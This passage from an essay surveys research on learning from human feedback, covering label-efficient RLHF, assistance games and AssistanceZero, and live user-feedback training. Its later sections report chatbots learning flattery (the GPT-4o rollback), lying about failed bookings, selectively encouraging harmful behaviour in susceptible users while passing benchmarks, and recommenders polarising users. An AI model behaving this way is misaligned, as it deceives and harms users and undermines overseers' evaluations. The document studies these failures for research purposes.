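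They prove that one existing method has at least a 16% chance of getting stuck like this for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with r_max / β, where r_max is the largest possible reward. If that ratio is 10, the method can be stuck for about 11,000 rounds. Always comparing new responses with the original model's doesn't reliably solve this. If the original responses are terrible, the new one nearly always wins, so the label gives little information about which new response is best. Li and Yan therefore compare a response from the current policy with one from the policy just before it. They prove that this avoids the exponential delay, though only in a simplified setting with no prompts.

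### From 200,000 labels to fewer than 20,000

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report the largest measured saving. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, each with one comparison between two responses. The preferences came from a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It scored both responses, converted the scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and used that probability to sample a choice.

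The researchers compared four procedures:

1. Offline: the starting model writes all the responses for labelling. A reward model learns from the labels and then scores new responses while the policy trains.
2. Periodic: after every 400 batches of 64 labels, both the reward model and the policy are retrained from their starting points on all the labels so far. The new policy writes the next responses for labelling.
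3. Online: the reward model and the policy are both updated after every batch of 64 labels.
4. Uncertainty-guided: the same as online, but the system chooses which two responses the judge compares.

Even the offline procedure trains the policy on its own new responses, so it is closer to RLHF than to DPO, although it has no labels for those responses.

For the last procedure, the model writes 16 responses to each prompt. Each of 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicts the judge's choice for every possible pair. As in the method of Shin and colleagues, the system picks the pair on which the predictions differ most. If every network gives the first response a 50% chance, the predictions don't differ, so the system doesn't ask the judge about two responses already predicted to be equally good.

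In one example, the prompt was to classify a comment about getting water from food as positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." A judge's choice in the first pair would mostly be about wording, while a choice in the second would show which answer the judge thinks is right.

The uncertainty-guided procedure performed as well with fewer than 20,000 labels as the offline one did with 200,000. Performance was the probability that the simulated judge would prefer the trained model's response to the starting model's, averaged over 1,000 prompts the trained model had not seen in training.

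#### Which change made the difference?

Asghari and colleagues plot a separate curve for each procedure but give a number only for the total improvement. They report that all three alternatives did much better than offline training as labels accumulated, and that choosing pairs by uncertainty did especially well. The periodic procedure collects 25,600 labels before its first new policy writes any responses for the judge. Until then it is identical to the offline procedure, so occasional retraining can't explain a tenfold gain in label efficiency at 20,000 labels.

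The online procedure differed from the offline one in more than whose responses were judged. It trained the policy on the responses that the reward model ranked highest and lowest out of 16, while the offline procedure used random pairs. It also added an "affirmative nudge" to the training signal. Normally, a response with a 70% chance of beating its rival gets a signal of 0.7 - 0.5 = +0.2, and the rival gets -0.2. The nudge adds a small positive number to both.

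Without the nudge, online training improved for a while and then collapsed. Stopping early or learning more slowly avoided the collapse but gave worse results. The nudge may help because it counteracts the tendency to make both responses less likely, which shifts probability to unknown other responses. When the researchers updated the policy directly from the choices, as DPO does, their best version beat offline training but fell well short of the online procedure with a reward model.

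The tenfold saving is therefore good evidence for the complete system, but weaker evidence about how much of the saving comes from labelling the model's own current responses. Researchers could isolate that effect by keeping the nudge, the updates and the way of choosing pairs the same, and changing only whether the starting model or the current one writes the responses for labelling.

The paper also projects a 1,000-fold saving, with a million labels doing the work of a billion. This comes from fitting a simple curve to each procedure's results:

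win rate = 1 - 0.5 × (n / a)^(-b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are chosen to fit the results. The offline curve has to extend from 200,000 labels to a billion, 5,000 times beyond the data. A small error in b would greatly change the answer, and either curve might not keep its shape. The 1,000-fold figure is therefore a guess about where the trend leads, unlike the tenfold figure, which was measured.

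### Judges who would notice the model changing

The judge in this experiment gives the same probabilities for a pair whether it is the first comparison or the 200,000th. It is also used to measure whether the trained model has improved, so any error in its predictions of human preferences counts as success when the policy learns it. The 2024 study likewise used its golden model for both labelling and evaluation, and Kim and colleagues assume a perfect, unchanging judge in their proofs. The measured savings are therefore in simulated labels.

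People might give more consistent labels here than they gave the virtual dog, because a general rise in their standards doesn't change which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer. Other changes still can. For example, someone who has just seen a chatbot invent a fact may start to prefer its shorter or more hedged answers, even when a longer one is correct, much as the crash video made people favour cautious driving in the study by Dandekar and colleagues.

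Choosing pairs by uncertainty could make this worse or better. It would spare people thousands of nearly identical responses, but it might give them harder decisions. Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too difficult for people as responses grow more complex, and suggest that AI could help by explaining why one response might be better. Those explanations would also influence people's judgments. Chatbot users who react during their own conversations are in a different position, because they want help and may not know that they are training anything.

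Researchers could test part of this by repeating the shuffle with people. One group would compare responses in the order that a learning model wrote them, with each choice changing what came next. A second group would compare the same pairs in random order. If the two groups chose differently, the labels would depend on having watched the model improve, and a simulator that judges each pair separately would not capture this effect.

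## Assistance games: learners that probe, ask and are taught

A chatbot in training can influence which responses people compare, but people only pick the better one. A learner that shares a task with someone can change that person's situation and watch what they do, ask a question once the answer matters, or learn from someone who can see what it has misunderstood.

### Opening different doors

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain a person's behaviour. It usually assumes that the person acts almost perfectly, and it uses behaviour from one fixed environment. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a learner that can change the environment. In the paper's example, a person walks through a maze towards a target that only they know, while the learner unlocks doors. Before each episode,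 the learner announces its policy, which amounts to choosing the maze's layout, and the person picks the best route through it.

They call a reward function feasible if the person's behaviour would be optimal under it. Behaviour in one maze leaves many reward functions feasible. One that gives every square the same reward is always feasible, because it makes every route equally good. As with comparisons, adding a constant to every reward makes no difference, and here neither does multiplying them all by a positive number. Rescaling is harmless because the learner would still help in the right way. The problem is reward functions that predict the same behaviour in this maze but different behaviour in the next one.

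Suppose a person in a maze can walk to room A or room B, and the episode ends when they arrive. The learner knows that A is worth 3 points to the person, but not whether B is worth 2 or 1. If the rooms are equally far away, the person goes to A in either case, so even a thousand recordings of the same maze would not show the learner how much B is worth.

Now the learner locks a door, so reaching A takes six extra steps. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%, A is worth only 3 × 0.9⁶ = 1.59. The person goes to B if B is worth 2 and to A if B is worth 1, so a single episode is enough to tell the two hypotheses apart.

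The learner needs enough influence for this to work. With three extra steps, A would still be worth 2.19, so the person would choose it either way. If the learner could never add more than three steps, it wouldn't need to know the value of B in this maze, but it would in a building where A was further away.

Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that a single episode can narrow the possible rewards to rescalings of the true ones, including the useless rescaling that makes them all zero. The theorem assumes that the person responds optimally and that the learner can give the person's actions any transition probabilities, which is far more control over the environment than unlocking doors.

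Even then, the learner would have to know the true rewards to design the right environment, so the result is more useful for checking a guess than for finding one. The learner also has to see what the person would do in every situation, not just the route they took. In the proof, the person is exactly indifferent between two actions in all situations but one, and the argument relies on them choosing a particular action each time. Someone who broke those ties differently would leave more reward functions feasible.

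The researchers' practical algorithm requires less. It picks a reward function that fits all the behaviour so far, partly at random, and does what would be best if that guess were right. If the person's response doesn't fit the guess, the algorithm rules it out. A car that worked this way might sometimes act on the guess that the untried route C is very good, so it would be less likely to keep taking route A for years.

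They tested this approach with simulated partners in a 7-by-7 maze containing three prizes, and in randomly generated environments with 200 situations. After a few episodes, the learner lost much less reward than standard inverse reinforcement learning, which had data on the partner from only one environment. When the partner sometimes made mistakes, extra recordings from the same environment helped, but recordings from new environments helped much more.

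Recordings of people in enough different mazes could provide some of that variety too. Kleine Büning and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations in slight variations of the environment where the system will work. A live learner has the further advantage of choosing the next maze after seeing what happened in the last one.

### A goal that only one player knows

The partner in the maze never tries to teach. It takes the best route available and leaves the learner to draw conclusions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a broader setting, now usually called an assistance game, in which both sides can help the learner learn. A person and an assistant act in the same environment. The person knows the goal and the assistant doesn't, but both receive the same reward:

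reward at each step = R(situation, person's action, assistant's action; goal)

The assistant tries to maximise the person's reward without adopting their desires as its own. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a robot helping someone who likes coffee. If the robot copied that person's reward function, it might learn to drink coffee, when it should learn to make it.

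In such a game, the most efficient behaviour for a person working alone may not be the best with an assistant watching. Suppose someone wants lemons, and the nearest one is in a pile of lemons and plums. If they walk to the pile, the assistant learns very little about which fruit they want. Walking a few steps further to a lemon on its own takes longer, but the assistant can then infer that they want lemons and collect the rest.

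*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out, however, that people may find it easier to demonstrate a task normally than to teach it well, because the best teacher has to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task. This may be why the robot described earlier, which did not assume people were teaching, did better.

### Why inference and action belong together

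An obvious alternative is to learn the reward function first and then pursue it. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* recalls that people once considered aligning AI with human values by applying inverse reinforcement learning to a huge database of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then training an AI to maximise the resulting reward function. The author calls this plan very naive and says that researchers proposed assistance games partly to address its problems.

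Shah, Freire and colleagues argued against separating the two stages in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). (This is not the Shah who analysed COACH.) As Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues recount in *AssistanceZero* (2025), Shah's team showed that if the person follows a fixed policy, finding the best assistant is a planning problem for a single agent that can't see everything relevant. The person's goal is one of the hidden facts, so the agent can weigh an action that reveals the goal against one that makes progress towards it.

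Inferring first and acting later is one possible plan in this game, so the best plan can't do worse. It can do better by choosing when to learn what the person wants. Suppose an assistant is helping to build a house. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. The foundation takes 20 blocks whatever the design. The roof takes another 20, which are equally likely to be stone or wood, and asking which loses 2 points for the person's time.

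An assistant that must know the goal before it starts will ask, and the pair will end up with 20 + 20 - 2 = 38 points. Another assistant lays the foundation while the person starts on the roof. The person's first roof block reveals the material, so the assistant doesn't need to ask and the pair earns all 40 points.

Sometimes the assistant should ask anyway:

value of asking = expected reward with the answer - expected reward without it - cost of asking

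If the person is busy elsewhere and won't reveal the material, guessing earns 0 points on average because it is equally likely to gain or lose 20. Asking is then worth 20 - 0 - 2 = 18 points. But if the material affects only one block of the chimney, asking is worth 1 - 0 - 2 = -1 point, so the assistant shouldn't ask. As with the dead-end side streets, the assistant couldn't use disagreement between reward models to decide when to ask.

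*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) applies similar reasoning to chatbots, where the best strategy depends on whether a clarifying question can raise the expected accuracy of the answer.

Separate reward inference is still useful despite this argument. An explicit reward function can be inspected and given to a different agent, and planning under uncertainty about a goal may take far more computation than planning for a known one. The best assistant for an assumed human policy is also not guaranteed to be best if people behave differently.

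### Assistants that learned to ask

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained pairs of agents to collect objects on a small grid in ten-step episodes. Both agents gained a point when either collected the right kind of object and lost a point when either collected the wrong kind. Only one agent, the principal, knew which kind was right, and the two could communicate only by moving.

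The table shows the average joint reward on new arrangements of objects. In one version the principal could move without penalty, and in the other each of its moves carried a penalty of 0.4 points.

| Who collected the objects | Free moves | Costly moves |
|---|---|---|
| Principal alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Principal and an assistant without memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Principal and an assistant with memory | 4.6 | 3.6 |
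| Principal and an assistant that could see the goal | 4.9 | 4.0 |

When moving carried a penalty, the assistant earned 3.2 of the pair's 3.6 points. The principal made a small movement, or none at all, and the assistant worked out the rest. Staying still was informative because both agents had learned when the principal would normally move.

Other versions led the assistant to look for information. When each agent could see only the neighbouring squares, the assistant followed the principal until a move revealed the goal. In another version, the assistant already knew the goal half the time, so the principal had less reason to volunteer it. When it didn't know, the assistant moved into the principal's view, which worked as a question. The principal then approached the object, and took one more step towards it only if the agents should collect it.

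The researchers tested the assistants with people by pairing ten participants with ten trained assistants. Each person played 20 games with the assistant and 20 alone, in a version where the agents saw images of the grid. People averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 alone, a significant improvement. The assistants scored 4.6 with the artificial principals they had trained with.

In 12% of the games with people, the assistant went after the wrong fruit throughout. Without those games, the average rose to 4.7, about the same as with the artificial principals. This suggests that misunderstanding the person was the main problem. The comparison slightly favours the games with people, because it removes failures from them but not from the games with artificial principals.

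Woodward and colleagues attribute the misunderstandings to co-adaptation, in which two agents develop habits that suit each other. In one experiment, a trained pair always made the same first move, but its direction varied between training runs. Two agents can give such a habit a meaning that a newcomer cannot know. The researchers suggest training each assistant with many partners.

### Helping people build in Minecraft

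Laidlaw and colleagues tested assistance games on a much harder task. In their version of the building game Minecraft, only the person sees a blueprint of the house. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints and over 20,000 actions, although most actions are impossible at any given step. As in the example above, a correct change to the building earns a point and an incorrect one loses a point.

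A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, hardly helped. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. The best of several variants built 7% of the house. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from placing blocks so that it can place them itself.

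The paper's own method, AssistanceZero, adapts AlphaZero, which learned to play Go and chess by looking ahead through possible moves. A network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search uses those estimates to compare possible actions. With the same simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158.

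AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action, but this doesn't weaken the argument for joining them. It revises its predictions after every step and takes its remaining uncertainty into account when planning, so it never has to settle on one blueprint before starting work.

#### The simulated builder

To train the assistant, the researchers needed a model of how people build, so they recorded 18 episodes with five people. In half, the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The researchers then compared models that tried to maximise reward, models that imitated the recordings, and models that used the imitated behaviour as a starting point for planning.

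| Model of the person | Prediction error for people building alone (lower is better) | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-maximising (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of all the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

The reward-maximising models built much too quickly. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small mistakes accumulated and left it well behind real builders. Imitation with planning came closest to real builders overall, so the researchers used it to train their final assistant.

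#### Tests with 16 people

They compared this assistant with two others. The first had learned to predict what a builder would do next, and was meant to resemble tools that autocomplete code. The second was a copy of the first, trained further to imitate the experienced helper. The results with the simulated builder were as follows.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by the assistant |
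|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates the helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying orders. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert.

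Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. If it built a wall one block too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. A correction is strong evidence about the blueprint because the person has seen the mistake and chosen to fix it. A recording of someone building alone contains no corrections of the assistant's mistakes.

This is good evidence that an assistant trained with simulated people can help real ones, including with houses it never saw in training. It is weaker evidence that assistance games beat the usual way of training chatbots, because the helper's recordings covered only about nine episodes and there was no full RLHF assistant to compare with. The researchers thought RLHF would be hard to apply because people would struggle to judge whether, say, a single step left was more useful than a step up.

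AssistanceZero also faced an easier inference problem than many real assistants would. Its training reward came from the true blueprint, and the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses. The assistant had to work out which house someone wanted, but the researchers had already decided that the goal was to match a blueprint.

### What theory can guarantee

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML) studies how quickly a person and an assistant can learn to work together over many rounds. In each round, the person has a private preference and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then see the reward.

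The difficulty is that actions also serve as signals, and the two sides have to agree on what the signals mean. With ten possible preferences and five actions each, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies, so the two can't simply try them all. The researchers measure success by

assistance regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) - (total reward earned)

They prove that efficient algorithms can make the average regret per round shrink towards zero or below when α is 1 - 1/e, or about 63%. So if the best pair would earn 1,000 points over a long enough run, the learners are guaranteed to earn close to 632 or more. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in every such game unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

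In their solution, the person follows a strategy that rarely changes, and the assistant adapts quickly when it does. The assistant keeps a separate small learner for each action the person can take, and updates only the one for the action it has just seen.

Total regret grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, so halving the average regret takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the learner and the person agree beforehand on a code that lets the person signal a change of strategy, total regret grows roughly as T^(1/2), and halving the average takes four times as many rounds.

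The guarantee makes strong assumptions for reward inference. The assistant sees the reward after every round, as if a passenger honestly scored every drive. The person has to follow the prescribed algorithm. Preferences may change from round to round, but the changes can't depend on what the assistant has done. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if they can, there are fundamental limits on learning to assist optimally. The main results therefore don't cover a passenger who grows bored with route A because the car keeps taking it.

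### The recordings inside the simulator

Real people rarely have the patience for millions of training episodes. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) gives this as a reason for training assistants with simulated users before testing them with real ones. But a simulator based on recordings lacks whatever the recordings leave out, and one based on assumptions about how people ought to act may be even worse.

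In an assistance game, the model of the person serves as a reaction mapping, because the assistant uses it to infer the goal from each action. Laidlaw and colleagues found that assistants trained with reward-maximising builders generally did worst when paired with other simulated builders. An assistant that expects perfect play may treat a mistake as a deliberate instruction.

An assistant can still misread what people want even if it assumes that they make occasional random mistakes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who were still learning which options were best for them, and found that an assistant that ignored this learning could do worse than no assistant at all. For example, someone may order an unfamiliar dish out of curiosity and not want it again, but such an assistant would take the order as evidence of a preference.

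In Minecraft, recordings of people building alone were almost as useful for predicting how people build with a helper as recordings of people who had one. A model that imitated solo builders had an error of 2.15 when predicting people with a helper, compared with 2.06 for a model that had learned from people with a helper. However, the helper was an experienced human, so the recordings couldn't show how people react to an AI that repeatedly builds the wrong thing. Some might stop outlining their plans and do everything themselves.

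The 16 participants worked with such an AI, and it still saved them effort. This is the best reply to the objection, since a simulator can be wrong in many ways without leading the assistant to bad decisions. But each person built only one house with the assistant, so the test couldn't show whether people would learn to rely on it, work around it or give it clearer signals over several weeks.

Conversation gives a simulated user more ways to be unrealistic. In preliminary experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an assistant earned rewards for drawing out what a simulated user wanted. The user was so cooperative that it answered even vague questions by revealing the next part of its goal. The assistant soon over-optimised against this simulator, learning to keep asking whether the user wanted to add anything else. This did not work on harder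 tasks that required specific questions, so the researchers trained with a stricter simulated user.

More realistic simulators can expose such weaknesses before people encounter them. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that ordinary chatbots are poor at playing users, and trained a model to do so on what users had written in a large collection of real conversations. Assistants performed worse with this simulated user than with chatbots playing the part. The recordings helped make the simulator more realistic, but the users in them were reacting to the assistants available at the time.

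Researchers can also test an assistant with a simulated user that differs from the assistant's own model of the user, as *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) does. This is a better test of whether the assistant can cope with being wrong about people, but it would not reveal an error that both models share.

AssistanceZero revises its estimate of the blueprint during a session, but it does not retrain its model of how people build. If someone breaks a correct block just to see what the assistant will do, it can interpret this only through patterns it learned in training. Researchers could record people working with the trained assistant, refit the simulated builder to those recordings and train the assistant again. Each round of recordings would include reactions to the assistant's latest behaviour, although people who had used several versions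 might no longer react like newcomers.

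## GPT-4o and simulated users: when training follows live user reactions

Developers can avoid the errors of a simulated user by training on the reactions of real ones. Chatbot users give feedback for free, and they have problems of their own that they want solved. Their reactions are still not necessarily better evidence of what people want than labels from paid annotators. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that it had trained partly on such reactions, because the new version was too flattering and agreeable.

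### An update that users seemed to like

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call such excessive agreement sycophancy. By Sunday OpenAI had recognised the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

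The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It calls this an early assessment and reports no test with the ratings removed, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

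A few days earlier, OpenAI had said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, someone may enjoy ChatGPT's compliments at first but find after a month that they mean nothing.

The update generally did well in offline evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because such tests also measure thumbs ratings, among other things. If users rate flattery highly, their ratings will both train the model to flatter and make the flattering version look better in the test.

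Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional trial phase before some releases and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

OpenAI also planned more personalisation, which could bring some of the problem back. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in *From Preference Data to Personalization* and found that putting a matching user profile directly before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. But OpenAI mainly meant giving users more control over ChatGPT's personality, which may not have the same effect.

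### Real ratings, stored before training

The ratings came from real conversations, but OpenAI collected them before training on them. Users could not object to a change in the model until they received a version that had it.

OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned old ratings into scores for new responses, but Meta has published a similar method in detail. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a chatbot's message with a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages received one, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in their million training examples. They checked the reward model against ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained to earn hearts. The reward model's average scores for these versions correlated at 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts.

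Next, they trained the chatbot to earn high scores from this model, as well as separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions in a live test, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | -4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | -16% | 2.8% |

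The 28% increase is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. People often use a heart to end a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to end conversations itself. It answered one greeting with a farewell, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn.

The chatbot couldn't change the stored hearts, but it could still exploit a reward model fitted to them. The correlation of 0.95 came from chatbots that hadn't been trained to raise the score, so it couldn't show how well the score would work as a training target. The reward model correctly predicted that users would give more hearts. But a heart is an imperfect sign that the user was helped, and predicting hearts more accurately would not fix that part of the problem.

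### Simulated users who reward bad advice

A chatbot that trains repeatedly on reactions to its latest behaviour has more opportunities to exploit those reactions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users several months before the GPT-4o update. In each round, the current chatbot talked to users played by another language model, which also supplied their ratings. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings and used the new version in the next round. Their training method needs only a good or bad label for each response, so it suits thumbs ratings better than methods that need comparisons.

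The conversations lasted one or two exchanges and covered four kinds of request.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting a harmful desire, such as drug use | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user doing it and enjoying it at first | Leave out the drawbacks |
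| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The chatbot started as a safety-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It behaved well in nearly all cases at first, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Problematic behaviour also increased significantly in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated user could be won over by harmful means. Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users reward sensible advice. Even when only 2% of them rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from details about their character and encouraged only them.

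For example, suppose honest advice gets a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 20% of susceptible ones, while encouragement gets one from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible ones. If 2% of users are susceptible, giving everyone honest advice gets 78.8% approval, and encouraging everyone gets 11.6%. Encouraging only the susceptible users gets the highest approval, 80.2%, but this is only 1.4 percentage points more than honest advice for everyone, so a developer might not notice anything unusual.

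Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity could miss it too. Scores often changed little after training, and when 2% of therapy users were susceptible, the chatbot scored the same as the original model.

The researchers tried two kinds of remedy. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve benchmark scores, so a developer might wrongly conclude that it had worked.

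The other remedy used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to suggest that the user might not want to travel. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that got through.

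All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers had designed them to reward bad behaviour. It is therefore good evidence of what training can do if such users exist, but it can't show how common they are.

### Helping the person or changing the reaction

A learner can get good reactions by improving outcomes, but also by changing what the person believes or even wants. The booking chatbot got good ratings by giving users a false belief, much like the robot hand that only seemed to have grasped a ball. The learner doesn't need to intend this, because training reinforces whatever behaviour came before a good rating.

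*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) examines this problem formally. When an agent learns a reward function while trying to maximise it, human feedback becomes one of the things it can optimise. The paper calls a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward function it arrives at depends only on the environment and is outside the agent's control. Learning from a fixed set of recordings fits this description, because a new agent can't change reactions that people have already had. But an earlier agent may have influenced those reactions. If last year's chatbot flattered its users, their stored ratings will reflect the flattery.

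Deciding what an agent should do is even harder if the agent can change what people want. Suppose the passenger values route A at 2 and route C at -5, but would come to value C at 5 after a month of taking it. The car should stick to A if the passenger's present wishes count, but should have switched to C if their later wishes do. Better measurement of reactions won't settle which wishes should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment for such cases and finds that each may either allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

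A system that plans ahead can get more reward by changing people's tastes. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a simulated recommender that learned to polarise users with its early suggestions, so that later ones matching their new opinions would succeed more consistently. Williams and colleagues also tried training over up to ten steps, but it was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm over the short conversations. There is better evidence that chatbots can learn to exploit what people already reward than that they can learn to cultivate new tastes over a long period.

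### What real users reward

Studies since 2024 have found some of the same weaknesses in real people's feedback. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which they discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants rated sycophantic responses as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, even though the sycophantic responses made them less willing to repair the relationship.

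In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. They looked for ones in which Claude might distort someone's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these got more thumbs-up ratings than average.

People gave below-average ratings when there were signs that they had actually acted against their own values, often because they regretted what they had done. But they gave above-average ratings when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, since people who don't know they have been misled have no reason to complain.

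These results are correlations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better response. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues also used a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, to pick the best of up to 32 responses to prompts designed to elicit this behaviour. This didn't change the rate of problematic responses much. Training on human preferences therefore doesn't necessarily amplify the problem, but developers can't rely on it to remove the problem.

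Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared votes from real users of Chatbot Arena with two sets of labels from annotators. When a user had made an invalid moral claim, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 percentage points. Crowdworkers pretending to be users favoured it by 3.4 points, while annotators in a project designed to capture diverse values favoured the less agreeable response by 2.3 points.

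Across all kinds of claims, though, the crowdworkers preferred agreement slightly more than the Arena voters did, at 10.6 points compared with 8.6. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. The datasets also contained different people, prompts and responses. The comparison doesn't show that real use makes feedback more sycophantic, but it gives no reason to assume that real users' votes are better evidence.

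### People who perform for the system

People can also try to influence the learner, like a passenger who sighs on purpose. Cui and colleagues warn that this could harm others, for example if someone manipulated a hospital robot designed to move through busy walkways without disrupting them.

If a car has only one passenger, exaggerated sighs may be harmless or even helpful, because they make the passenger's wishes clearer, just as livelier faces were easier to interpret in the Mario study. But suppose two people share the car. One loses 1 point on the motorway, and the other loses 3 on back streets. If both react honestly, the car takes the motorway. If the first passenger sighs as though they lose 5 points on the motorway, the car takes the back streets, and the total loss rises from 1 to 3. The second passenger then has a reason to exaggerate too.

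People who know exactly how a system uses their reactions may perform for it, but people who don't know can't give informed consent. Cui and colleagues told participants little in advance, but obtained their consent to be recorded and debriefed them at the end. A product that learns continuously has no end at which to debrief its users. Cui and colleagues also warn that companies or campaigners could secretly record reactions to advertisements or political messages to infer people's beliefs or make the messages more persuasive.

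Even when people rate a response deliberately, they can reveal more than they expect. In the study by Han and colleagues, each training example included the user's reaction and up to ten turns of the conversation. Sharma and colleagues note that Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than others.

### Learning from the code people keep

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has had more success with feedback from live use. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which they can accept or ignore. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes retraining the model repeatedly on these responses. It took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update.

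In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns this much on average:

0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25

The model should therefore make a suggestion only when the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers did the same amount of work with both models, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. They benefited mainly from having fewer bad suggestions to ignore.

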